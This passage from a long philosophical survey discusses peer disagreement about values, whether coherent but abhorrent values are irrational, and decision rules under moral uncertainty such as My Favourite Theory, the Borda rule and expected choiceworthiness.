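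This answer works for Clarisse, but Setiya's list of shocking values also includes maximizing total happiness whoever gets trampled on. That is close to utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. In a survey that Cosker-Rowland cites, 23% of tenured moral philosophers favoured consequentialism and 35% favoured deontology, which gives a central place to duties and prohibitions. Vavova thinks that the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard probably should treat each other as peers, so a value system can shock people and still have defenders whose opinions count.

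Vavova accepts that friends and philosophers who share enough common ground should become agnostic about some hard questions. On these questions the evidence is murky and people are prone to bias, so they have reason for doubt even before they meet anyone who disagrees.

### Where one dispute ends and another begins

Elga's and Vavova's arguments both depend on how much Ann has to set aside. In *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness*, Fritz (2016) argues that this creates a dilemma for conciliatory views.

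If Ann and Beth disagree only about abortion, Ann can use her views about souls and rights to distrust Beth. Fritz thinks that this risks permitting dogmatism. It also makes the right response depend on whether Ann thinks of abortion as its own topic or as part of a larger one, and nothing important should depend on such a superficial choice.

Fritz denies that a dispute over the whole cluster would leave Ann with no reason to trust Beth, since opponents generally share many other moral beliefs. Ann and Beth presumably agree that cruelty is wrong and that people should look after their children, and this is good evidence that Beth's moral judgement is reliable. Fritz concludes that conciliatory views would, implausibly, require people to revise some of their most secure moral beliefs.

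The argument about shared background is strongest for ordinary political opponents and weak for someone like Clarisse. A harder case for Vavova is someone in between, whose moral judgement is excellent by our standards except that they see nothing wrong with slavery. We share plenty of common ground on which to judge this person reliable, so on Vavova's view their opinion should carry weight, but few people would want to become less sure that slavery is wrong.

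One reply is that agreement from other people also counts as evidence. Vavova notes that someone can reasonably remain fairly confident if 70 of their peers agree with them and 30 do not. Küspert (2023), in *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism*, similarly argues that anyone who treats disagreement as evidence against a moral belief should treat agreement as evidence for it. Today, the agreement of nearly everyone else would outweigh a lone defender of slavery. But this reply makes our confidence depend on the present majority, and it would have given little support to people who opposed slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it.

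As Sherman reports, McGrath concedes that abolitionists had good reason to think that financial interests in the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgement. They could think this without assuming that slavery was wrong, because money also distorts judgement on other subjects. Sherman tentatively thinks that supporters of equality for women and of same-sex marriage can find comparable advantages over their opponents today. Such reasons for discounting an opponent's view respect Independence, but they require evidence about particular opponents, and they would not apply to a stranger who had nothing to gain from having shocking values.

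### Reasons to stand firm

Steadfast views allow people to keep much or all of their confidence when a peer disagrees. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, who defends one, imagines two peers with the same evidence, which in fact supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One correctly arrives at 0.2, while the other misjudges the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who was right should have to move as far as the person who was wrong. Christensen answers that the peer's opinion is only one piece of evidence. It gives both people equal reason to move, but the one who started at 0.8 has a further reason, because the original evidence never supported 0.8.

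Setiya's own solution in ethics is close to Kelly's. According to Kurth's 2013 review of *Knowing Right from Wrong*, Setiya holds that justification in ethics is "biased toward the truth", so the evidence supports only the moral beliefs of the person who is right. That person may dismiss the stranger without arrogance. But the stranger is equally convinced of being right, and Setiya's account gives neither of them a neutral way to find out which of them is.

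David Enoch and Ralph Wedgwood defend standing firm without requiring the person to be right. In *Not just a truthometer*, Enoch (2010) argues that people cannot treat themselves merely as instruments with a certain rate of accuracy. Mia has to assess Leo's reliability from her own point of view, and much of her evidence is how often she thinks he has been right. A new disagreement can therefore count against his reliability. Elga's horse race case shows the danger of repeating this reasoning many times. Enoch doesn't replace the equal weight view with another formula. He thinks there is little to say about peer disagreement in general, because the right response depends on what else a person has reason to believe.

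Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, argues for a similar conclusion by appealing to moral intuitions. He claims that only a person's own intuitions can guide their reasoning directly, so it is rational to have a basic trust in them that does not extend to everyone else's, though disagreement may still call for some loss of confidence. Mogensen (2016), in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, argues that because we trust our own moral intuitions without positive evidence that they are reliable, we must extend the same trust to other people's, and suspend judgement when the two conflict. They disagree about whether the mere fact that an intuition is one's own can be a reason to trust it.

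Many people feel that standing firm despite disagreement is more appropriate in ethics than elsewhere. *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, by Fritz and McPherson, gives the example of someone who thinks homosexuality is permissible and knows that an enormous number of people, past and present, disagree. It seems reasonable for this person to remain confident. But a diner who calculates an 18% tip on $45 as $8.10 should become less confident if many friends get $8.20. High stakes don't explain the difference, because the diner should become less confident even if the number were a code to disarm a bomb.

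Fritz and McPherson argue that denying objective moral facts does not easily explain why moral disagreement should matter less than other disagreement. The proposed explanation is that if there are no such facts, other people's moral opinions can't be evidence that one has missed them. They say this works only on crude versions of the idea, such as one on which moral judgements are bare feelings, and those versions also imply that it isn't irrational to hold two contradictory moral judgements. A more plausible version has to make sense of the thought "I might be wrong about this", which makes it harder to explain why disagreement should matter less. They suggest that standing firm may itself be morally important, which a believer in moral facts could also accept.

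Philosophers disagree about whether conciliatory views are true, so anyone who accepts one may have to become less confident in it. Dixon discusses this objection at length in *No Hope for Conciliationism*. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) argues that the debate depends on the broader question of whether evidence about the quality of our own thinking should change what we believe about the world. Justin regards that question as open, but thinks that conciliatory views probably follow if the answer is yes.

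### When the disagreement is total

Vavova's most extreme character, Zelda, disagrees with us about everything, moral and non-moral. We share no beliefs with her that we could use to judge who is more reliable, and the positions differ sharply in what they permit in this case.

On one reading, Independence requires me to revise my beliefs unless I have independent reason to think I am the more reliable party. I can't have such a reason in Zelda's case, so I would have to give up nearly everything I believe. Vavova rejects this reading because it amounts to demanding a non-question-begging answer to complete scepticism. On the weaker reading she prefers, I must revise only if I have good independent reason to think that Zelda is at least as reliable as I am. I have no such reason, so Zelda's disagreement doesn't require me to change my mind, though it doesn't entitle me to call her less reliable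 either.

Setiya objects that this only changes the form of the scepticism. If there is no fact about how reliable I should think Zelda is, on the equal weight view there should be no fact about how confident I should be after meeting her. Vavova answers that conciliatory views concern only one kind of evidence. A principle for using known probabilities, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, does not apply when the probabilities are unknown, and people then rely on their other evidence. Similarly, someone who had good reasons to think that causing needless suffering is wrong still has them after meeting Zelda. This assumes that they may take those reasons at face value, which Vavova hopes is true but does not prove.

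Setiya and Kelly hold that whichever side has judged the evidence correctly may stay confident, and the other should change its view. Wedgwood's view is more permissive, since it implies that two people with coherent but opposed intuitions could both rationally keep their views. If Zelda's basic moral intuitions conflict with ours, Mogensen's argument supports suspending judgement about the questions those intuitions concern.

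None of these arguments justifies giving Zelda's values a credence of zero. Having no reason to trust her doesn't prove that she is wrong, so her values keep whatever small credence they had before she spoke.

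## Whether a consistent but abhorrent value system can be irrational

Clarisse, Vavova's homicidal sociopath, gives us little reason to doubt our own values, but whether she is irrational to hold hers is a separate question. Almost everyone in this debate accepts that values can be irrational if they are inconsistent or depend on false beliefs. They disagree about whether abhorrent values with neither fault can be irrational too.

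### What consistency and true beliefs rule out

Preferences are cyclic if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This breaks transitivity, one of the four conditions for turning a ranking into numbers. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a story about a corrupt dean to show what can go wrong. An academic is offered a full professorship at $5,000. They prefer it to an associate professorship at $5,500 because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays much more.

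The dean charges $20 for each swap. The academic pays to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, then the assistant post for the associate post, and finally the associate post for the full professorship. They now have the contract they started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

An academic who knew the dean's plan could foresee that taking the associate post would lead them to buy back the original contract, so they would accept the first swap and stop there. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean first offers to let the academic keep the full professorship for $20. If they refuse, he offers the associate post for free, and if they refuse that, the assistant post for free.

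The academic can work backwards from the last offer, where they would accept the assistant post. The second offer is therefore really a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and they would take the associate one. The first offer is then a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. If they prefer the full professorship by more than $20, they pay, although they could have kept it without paying by refusing all three offers.

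This argument assumes that people should judge each choice only by what they can still get from that point on. Some philosophers reject the assumption and think a rational person could plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan. Gustafsson thinks this approach has serious problems.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish what anyone should want, because the academic could remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Correcting false beliefs is similarly limited, because it mostly changes what people want as a means to something else. A torturer whose preferences are transitive and whose relevant beliefs are true passes both tests.

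The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume accepted this result. He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

### Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's best-known counterexample to Hume, from 1984, is a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way unless it will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows he will regret this, but he doesn't care about the regret. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) quotes Parfit's verdict: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

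A follower of Hume could say that the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays is irrational because he fails to treat like cases alike. Pain feels the same on Tuesdays, so someone who wants to avoid it on other days should want to avoid it then too. But as Chappell points out, the man could meet this requirement by becoming indifferent to all future agony, which would make him more consistent without making him more rational. Parfit concluded that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they care about now.

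Subjectivists about reasons, who think all reasons come from a person's desires, can resist this conclusion. David Sobel suggests that they could add the principle that if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. The man will want the agony to stop when it comes, so he already has a reason to prevent it. Chappell replies that this gives him a reason to act but still no reason to want to avoid the agony. The principle would also give the same standing to a future desire to be in agony, or to count blades of grass. Chappell finds this troubling because the desire to avoid agony seems warranted in a way the others do not, but a subjectivist denies that any desire is warranted in this sense.

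Sharon Street argues that Parfit's man seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) sets out this argument and answers it. If the man's preferences change at midnight, it is almost as if a different person takes over his body every Tuesday, and his earlier self may be morally wronging that person. If his indifference lasts through Tuesday, he may be more like a Buddhist monk who calmly detaches from the pain of hot coals. Street calls this second man Indy and supposes that a strange evolutionary history made him detached from pain on Tuesdays. It is not obviously irrational for Indy to schedule pain for a day when it won't bother him.

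Chappell replies that Indy does not really care about the date. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and conclude that it was Tuesday. To separate the date from the experience, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine. One would make him suffer intensely on Tuesday while he believed it was Wednesday, so he could not detach himself from the pain. The other would make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. Indy does care about suffering on Tuesdays if he chooses the Wednesday session, and Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said if he chooses the Tuesday one.

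This reply removes Street's explanation of why Indy seemed reasonable. But the claim that choosing the Tuesday session is irrational still depends on intuition, and according to Vavova, Street thinks our intuitions about such people may fail us once we really understand how different from us they would be.

### The coherent Caligula

Street's other main example is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants other people to suffer as much as possible. He is harder to fault than Parfit's man because his values need not include arbitrary exceptions for particular days of the week. He also understands all the facts, including what the suffering is like for his victims. Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values and the non-moral facts. On this view, Caligula has reason to torture people and makes no mistake by the standards of his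 own values.

A moral realist can say that Caligula fails to see an independent moral truth. Street answers that if there were such a truth, we would probably have missed it too. There are countless coherent value systems, including Caligula's and that of someone who cares only about counting blades of grass, so believing that ours happens to match an independent truth would be like expecting to win a lottery.

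In *Moral Lottery* (2011), Chappell objects to the odds in Street's argument. We know that each lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how a lottery works, but nothing similar requires us to think that Caligula's values are as likely to be true as ours. Street's argument works only if we set the odds without relying on our values, as conciliatory views require in disputes between peers, and Chappell sees no reason to do so. But Caligula could also use his own values to set the odds, and he would conclude that we had missed the truth.

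Bernard Williams reached a conclusion close to Street's from a theory about reasons. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if they could come to be motivated to do it by reasoning soundly from motives they already have. Sound reasoning includes correcting false beliefs, so a man who wants gin has no reason to drink from a glass that contains petrol, even if he thinks it is gin. It also includes imagination. Smith notes in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that Williams thought we can criticize people who lack a desire they would have if they vividly imagined its object.

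Many cruel people might change if they vividly imagined what their victims feel, but the coherent Caligula has already done so and enjoys it. On Williams's account, he has no reason to stop. This follows only if a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. Parfit rejected that premise, and so does Chappell, who adds that if we never have a reason to want anything, it is hard to see why wanting something should give us a reason to pursue it.

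### Whether all rational agents would want the same things

Michael Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* connected a person's reasons with what they would want if they were fully rational, and claimed that all fully rational agents would want the same things. This claim is stronger than a prediction that people's values will converge in practice, because it covers every possible rational agent. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement could be an accident. On Smith's view, Caligula could not be fully rational if he kept his values.

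Smith expected better moral arguments to lead people to agree about what is desirable, and their desires to change accordingly. He now calls this defence of convergence a failure. His counterexample involves two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who resemble Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. After careful thought, each rejects the other's premises for reasons they find satisfactory. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to one another. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would need to know whose premises are credible. We can't settle this by appealing to the moral facts, because Smith was using convergence to show that moral facts exist.

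Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard; a good parasite, for example, succeeds in living off its host. An agent acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them, and Smith argues that an ideal agent does what it has reason to do as reliably as possible. Its own later desires or other agents could get in the way. It would be most reliable if all agents wanted everyone to have the abilities they need to pursue their aims, and wanted not to interfere with one another. Smith concludes that anyone who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism, whatever else they want.

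Caligula clearly falls short of Smith's ideal for agents. He might be powerful enough to dominate everyone else, but Smith would say that his success was fragile because it depended on his remaining the strongest. Caligula could accept that risk. He could also admit that he is a poor agent by Smith's standard and ask why he should care, since knowing what makes a good parasite gives nobody a reason to become one. To answer him, Smith needs the premise that falling short of the ideal is a failure of reason, and a follower of Hume would deny it.

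### Opposing values without calling them irrational

People who think that Caligula is perfectly rational can still try to stop him. Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive to treat her better. Williams thought we could call this man selfish or brutal, even if he had no reason to change. Vavova makes a similar point about Street's comparison between coherent eccentrics and an alien species. If the aliens thought it permissible to kill us and take over the Earth, we would have to take them seriously as a threat, even if their opinion was no evidence against ours.

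Realists think it is a fact that Caligula's torture is wrong, and that he has missed this fact. They can disagree about whether missing it also makes him irrational. As Chappell presents Parfit's view, people who don't care about what matters are open to rational criticism, much like people who ignore evidence. Another realist might say that Caligula reasons well but is mistaken.

On a simple subjectivist account of moral language, "torture is wrong" means that torture conflicts with the speaker's own values. We and Caligula therefore both speak truly when we say that torture is wrong and he says that it isn't. Many people find it hard to accept that we don't contradict each other, but we still have what Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude. On Gilbert Harman's account, obligations depend instead on shared intentions to cooperate. As Smith describes it, only people with whom I share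 such intentions have moral obligations, so Caligula might have none. Smith thinks this is plainly false.

Expressivists think that the sentence "torture is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval of torture, and does not describe a fact. Quasi-realists, such as Simon Blackburn, are expressivists who try to explain why we can still call the sentence true. Sharon Street argues that quasi-realists have as much trouble as realists in explaining how we could know that it is true. Blackburn denies this in *Sharon Street on The Independent Normative Truth as such*.

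### Moral uncertainty without moral facts

A realist can treat moral uncertainty as uncertainty about a fact, and a subjectivist can treat it as uncertainty about what one would want after reflection. Non-cognitivists, including most expressivists, find it harder to explain because they think moral judgements are desires or similar attitudes, not beliefs.

Michael Smith raised the problem in 2002. As Lenman (2003) explains in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, Smith distinguished how certain people are of a moral judgement, how stable that certainty is when they get new information, and how important they think the object of the judgement is. A desire seems to have only strength and stability, so if its strength represents importance, nothing is left to represent certainty. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that someone can be unsure that autonomy has great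 value and nearly certain that bodily pleasure has moderate value.

Stability can't represent certainty, because someone who adopts the opinions of whichever newspaper they read last may be very sure of each opinion while they hold it. If non-cognitivists cannot explain certainty, it is unclear what Kira is doing when she divides her credence among four views about dinner.

Lenman suggested that when people wonder whether an act is wrong, they are wondering whether an ideal adviser, an improved version of themselves, would disapprove of it. But someone could know what the adviser would say and still doubt that the adviser was right. Michael Ridge tried to allow for that doubt by making moral certainty also depend on how strongly the person wants to follow the adviser, relative to their other desires.

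Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that, on Ridge's account, desires unrelated to morality would affect moral certainty. Suppose a woman's desire to follow her adviser has a strength of 6 and her other desires have an average strength of 3. She falls in love, and the average rises to 6. Her desire to follow the adviser was twice as strong as the average and now only equals it, so on this account she has become less sure of her moral views. Using the desire's absolute strength would avoid this result, but depression would then reduce her moral certainty by weakening all her desires. Desires also have no maximum strength that could correspond to complete certainty.

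Andrew Sepielli's account uses two attitudes, favouring and blaming, to separate certainty from importance. On this account, being nearly certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong means strongly favouring mild blame for it. MacAskill and colleagues object that depression could weaken these attitudes too. Someone might also favour blaming people for breaking promises only because a demon had threatened their family. *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, a 2021 paper by Nicholas Makins, explains certainty in terms of conflict between attitudes. But people can feel torn between two duties even when they have no doubt about either.

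Ridge developed the most promising answer after giving up his earlier account. He argues that certainty need not be a feature of any single desire. We usually measure someone's credence in an ordinary claim by what they would risk on its being true, and Ridge thinks we can do the same for moral claims. Suppose a man believes that if lying is wrong, he will lose $1,000 through bad karma each time he lies. If he would lie for any gain above $200 but not for less, and he cares about each dollar equally, his credence that lying is wrong is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2. The karmic penalty is the same whether he thinks lying would be a minor wrong or a serious one, so the test separates certainty from importance. It also puts moral and non-moral credences on the same scale.

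Imagining a belief in karma might change the man's credence that lying is wrong, though tests of ordinary beliefs have the same problem. A greater difficulty for non-cognitivists is the belief "if lying is wrong, I will lose $1,000". Someone can believe this without disapproving of lying, so "wrong" can't simply express disapproval there. Ridge's answer works only if non-cognitivists can explain such sentences, a task known as the Frege–Geach problem.

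The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests giving up non-cognitivism about moral attitudes without accepting moral facts. He would first describe people as having real credences about moral claims, as a realist does, and then explain how that description could apply in a world with only non-moral facts. He offers this as a hunch and has not worked out the second step.

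## Choosing under moral doubt without comparing stakes

People who have credences in moral claims still have to decide whether to act on those credences. Suppose someone half believes that eating meat is gravely wrong and would enjoy a vegetarian meal almost as much. Unlike Jane, who liked foie gras and risotto equally, this person gives up a little enjoyment by ordering the vegetarian meal. Ordering the meat seems reckless, but critics reply that doing so is wrong only if eating meat is in fact wrong, however unsure the person was.

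### Whether moral doubt should affect choice

The main argument for acting on moral doubt compares it with doubt about facts. Weatherson (2014) sets out this comparison in *Running Risks Morally* to reject it. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. It almost certainly contains syrup, but it might contain arsenic, so she should leave it out. Martha prefers steak to tofu and, after studying the arguments, is almost sure that eating meat is permissible. If Carla shouldn't risk killing people for a sweeter cake, perhaps Martha shouldn't risk a serious wrong for a nicer dinner.

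MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, add a case in which someone can't tell whether her doubt is factual or moral. Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If only factual doubt mattered, it could be extremely important for her to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, an implication MacAskill and Ord find bizarre.

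Weatherson thinks that Carla must leave out the syrup but Martha may eat the steak. He distinguishes the cases by the motive Martha would need to refuse the steak. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, so she could refuse only from a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Weatherson follows Michael Smith in calling this motive moral fetishism. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, and doesn't need the further thought that rescuing children is right.

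MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares both about morality itself and about what makes acts right or wrong. Someone who comes to see an act as wrong should start to care about whatever makes it wrong, and a concern for morality itself can prompt that change. In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, Sepielli (2016) denies that acting on moral doubt requires the suspect motive, and adds that the quality of people's motives doesn't determine what they should do. Weatherson also allows that people can properly avoid an act because it might be cowardly or unfair, so the objection leaves room for some kinds of moral caution.

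Weatherson's second argument is about self-interest. Bob gives a little credence to the view that appreciating beauty makes a person's life better, but he doesn't enjoy art. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks home without visiting a gallery. MacAskill and Ord answer that Bob could spend the time on something he enjoys. But they think that if he had two equally long routes home and one passed great architecture, he should take that one.

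Rules for handling moral doubt may also lead to a regress. Someone unsure which moral theory is right can be equally unsure which of these rules is right, since the philosophers who propose them disagree. Weatherson concludes that every theorist eventually has to judge people by a standard those people may not accept, and that this standard might as well be the moral truth. MacAskill and colleagues respond that theories of rational choice in general face this problem, and that no human has doubts at infinitely many levels.

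Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, objects that if people should act on their moral credences, someone certain of a false moral view should follow it and would not deserve blame. Harman's counterexample is Max, who kills innocent people to protect his Mafia family's finances because he is convinced that loyalty requires it, and who clearly deserves blame.

Harman also describes a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to conservative speeches, he has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is deeply wrong. If the possible wrong is grave enough, a cautious father would break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, because he knows that refusing would be treating her worse than her brother just because she is female.

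MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, and would excuse only people who have done their best to find out what is right. Harman thinks that some people reflect seriously, reach appalling conclusions and still deserve blame, because they don't care enough about their victims. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that a rule for moral doubt describes a person's best attempt to do what they really have reason to do. He would apply the rule to the credences people ought to have, so Max's conviction would count only if his evidence supported it. The father's 0.1 would also count for little if the speeches gave him no good reason for it.

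Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, calls the search for such rules "doomed to failure", partly because we could in principle work out what is right, whereas we may have no way, even in principle, to discover what an act will lead to. But being able to find an answer in principle doesn't help someone who has to choose now. The thousandth digit of π can be calculated, yet MacAskill and Ord point out that someone who hasn't calculated it should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is.

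Harman's cases are good evidence that some moral requirements apply regardless of what people believe. But the advice to do whatever is in fact right doesn't help a grant-maker who can't tell whether animals' welfare matters.

### Three rules that use only credences and rankings

MacAskill and Ord call an option "appropriate" if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs would choose it. Three rules say which options are appropriate without comparing one theory's numbers with another's:

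- My Favourite Theory: an option is appropriate if and only if the theory in which the person has most credence permits it.
- My Favourite Option: an option is appropriate if and only if no other option is more likely to be permissible. To find how likely an option is to be permissible, we add up the person's credences in the theories that permit it.
- The Borda rule: each theory gives an option a score equal to the number of available options it ranks lower minus the number it ranks higher. We multiply each score by the credence in that theory and add the results. The option with the highest total is appropriate.

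In the grant-maker's case, the all-species view ranks Leaflets first, Disease second and Cash third, and the humans-only view reverses the order. My Favourite Theory picks Leaflets if the grant-maker's credence in the all-species view is 0.6, and Cash if it is 0.4. My Favourite Option gives the same results, because each view permits only its top choice. Neither rule ever picks Disease, although both views rate it well.

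The Borda scores on the all-species view are 2 for Leaflets, 0 for Disease and −2 for Cash. On the humans-only view, they are −2, 0 and 2. With a credence of 0.6 in the all-species view, Leaflets gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4, Disease gets 0 and Cash gets −0.4. Disease never wins outright, and it ties with the other two options only when the credences are equal.

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option can disagree when there are more than two theories. Kira, who was choosing between three dishes, has four views about which are permissible. The view she has most credence in (0.4) is the only one that permits the pork pie, so she should order the pie under My Favourite Theory. But two other views, with credences of 0.3 and 0.2, permit the linguine. The linguine therefore has a 0.5 chance of being permissible, and she should order it under My Favourite Option.

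### Where the rules go wrong

The simple version of My Favourite Theory lets Jane order the foie gras, because the theory she finds most credible permits both dishes. It also gives strange results when two theories tie. If John is split equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, the rule lets him sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, revised it to fix both problems. When the favourite theory is indifferent, the person consults the next most credible one. When theories tie, the person must not follow one that they have violated more recently than the others.

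A harder problem is how to count theories. Suppose the grant-maker with a credence of 0.6 in the all-species view realizes that the view comes in two versions, which weigh insects slightly differently, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both versions still favour Leaflets. But the humans-only view, at 0.4, is now the most credible single theory, so the grant-maker should switch to Cash. MacAskill and Ord make this objection with two versions of utilitarianism.

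Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and Ord reply with the example of Tracy, who is 98% sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so her credence is spread over 98 versions at 1% each, which differ in a few rare cases. Her other 2% is in utilitarianism. If she has to choose between a larger total benefit and a more equal distribution, she should follow utilitarianism under My Favourite Theory, because she has more credence in it than in any single version of prioritarianism, although she is almost certain that this is wrong.

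Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory*, replies that if the 98 versions naturally belong together, there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If they don't, the objection depends on the view that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right. That view is My Favourite Option, which has its own problem.

MacAskill and Ord illustrate that problem with Ursula, who finds three theories roughly equally credible. From best to worst, the first ranks her options A, A′, C, B, the second C, B, A, A′, and the third B, A, A′, C. Ursula has A, and someone offers her B. She accepts because two of the three theories rank B above A. She then swaps B for C, and C for A′, because two of the three theories also favor each of those swaps. But all three theories rank A′ below A, so she ends up worse off according to every theory she takes seriously.

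Adding an option that nobody should choose can change which option wins under the Borda rule. If the grant-maker has a credence of 0.55 in the all-species view, Leaflets wins with a score of 0.2. Suppose the grant-maker also receives the application for migraine research, which is worse than Cash on both views. The scores become 0.75 for Leaflets, 0.8 for Cash and 1 for Disease, so under the rule the grant-maker should now fund Disease.

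None of the three rules depends on how much is at stake. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, a doctor called Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100. Splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks the chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all.

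| | Woman gets all | Split | Chimpanzee gets all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee doesn't count | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| Chimpanzee counts fully | 50 | 98 | 100 |

Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, so My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both forbid it. MacAskill and Ord think the person choosing should split it, because either alternative risks a grave wrong.

Gustafsson replies that objections of this kind need a common unit, which moral theories don't supply. In Susan's case, however, a very rough exchange rate is enough, because splitting the dose has the highest expected value unless a unit on one view is worth at least 24 times as much as a unit on the other. A defender of the two rules can resist the objection only by saying that even such a rough comparison is meaningless or arbitrary.

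### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory because of a problem that doesn't involve comparing theories. To adapt his case, suppose the grant-maker has a credence of 0.5 in each view. A new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but the grant-maker doesn't yet know which. Reading the paper will raise their credence in that view to 0.6. They will then choose between a partisan project and a compromise.

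| | Partisan project | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| On the view the paper supports | 5 | 4 |
| On the other view | 1 | 4 |

Whichever view the paper supports will become the grant-maker's favourite, and that view prefers the partisan project, so anyone who follows My Favourite Theory will choose it either way.

Before reading the paper, the grant-maker can work out that this plan is worse on both views than always choosing the compromise. If the all-species view is correct, the probability that the paper supports it is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, by Bayes' rule. The plan's expected value on that view is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, whereas the compromise is worth 4. The calculation for the humans-only view is the same. More generally, if the paper raises the credence in the view it supports by ε, the plan is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4.

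The projects on offer depend on what the paper argues, which may seem odd. Gustafsson gives a second version in which a chance event unrelated to the paper determines them instead. With the same change in credence, following My Favourite Theory is worth 5.3 on each view, and another available plan is worth 6.

The other rules fail in the same way. After the grant-maker reads the paper, the partisan project has a 0.6 chance of being right, so My Favourite Option picks it. The Borda rule also picks it, because its score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, against −0.2 for the compromise. Variance normalisation rescales theories so that their values are equally spread out, then weights them by credence. With only two options, the rescaling makes the gap between them the same size on both views, so this rule also favours the partisan project.

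A defender of the Borda rule or variance normalisation could score options against a larger set. Using every possible option fails because there are infinitely many, and on some theories their values have no upper limit. Using every plan available at the start leads to the compromise. But the grant-maker's choice after reading the paper would depend on projects no longer available, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

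Followers of My Favourite Theory could instead choose a plan before reading the paper and stick to it. Each view would then recommend the partisan project only if the paper supported that view, so neither would permit choosing it in both cases. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and that the moment of planning has no special status.

Another defence of the Borda rule is that MacAskill and colleagues recommend it for theories that only rank options. Gustafsson's case requires expected values, which such theories don't have. This defence does not apply to variance normalisation, which MacAskill and colleagues designed for theories that assign numerical values to options.

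The grant-maker can avoid the problem by choosing an exchange rate between the two views, keeping it fixed and maximizing expected value. Depending on the rate, they may choose the partisan project after one of the two results, but never after both. Gustafsson thinks any such rate is probably arbitrary, but that this may still be the best approach. Someone who finds an arbitrary rate worse than an occasional bad plan could reasonably keep My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson also leaves open the possibility that rational people should be certain of a single moral theory, though he admits this wouldn't tell them which one.

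## Weighing value systems by what is at stake

If the exchange rate between two moral views is fixed, the grant-maker can consider how much is at stake on each view as well as how likely each view is to be right. The standard rule for combining stakes and likelihood is to maximize expected choiceworthiness.

### The rule and the argument for it

To find an act's expected choiceworthiness, we multiply its score on each theory by the credence in that theory and add the results:

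EC(*A*) = *p*₁*CW*₁(*A*) + *p*₂*CW*₂(*A*) + … + *pₙCWₙ*(*A*)

Here *p*₁ is the credence in the first theory, and *CW*₁(*A*) is how choiceworthy act *A* is on that theory. The option with the highest total is appropriate. Suppose the grant-maker has a credence of 0.9 in the all-species view and takes the scores in the original table at face value. Leaflets gets 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18, Disease gets 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 9 = 14.4 and Cash gets 10, so the grant-maker should fund Leaflets.

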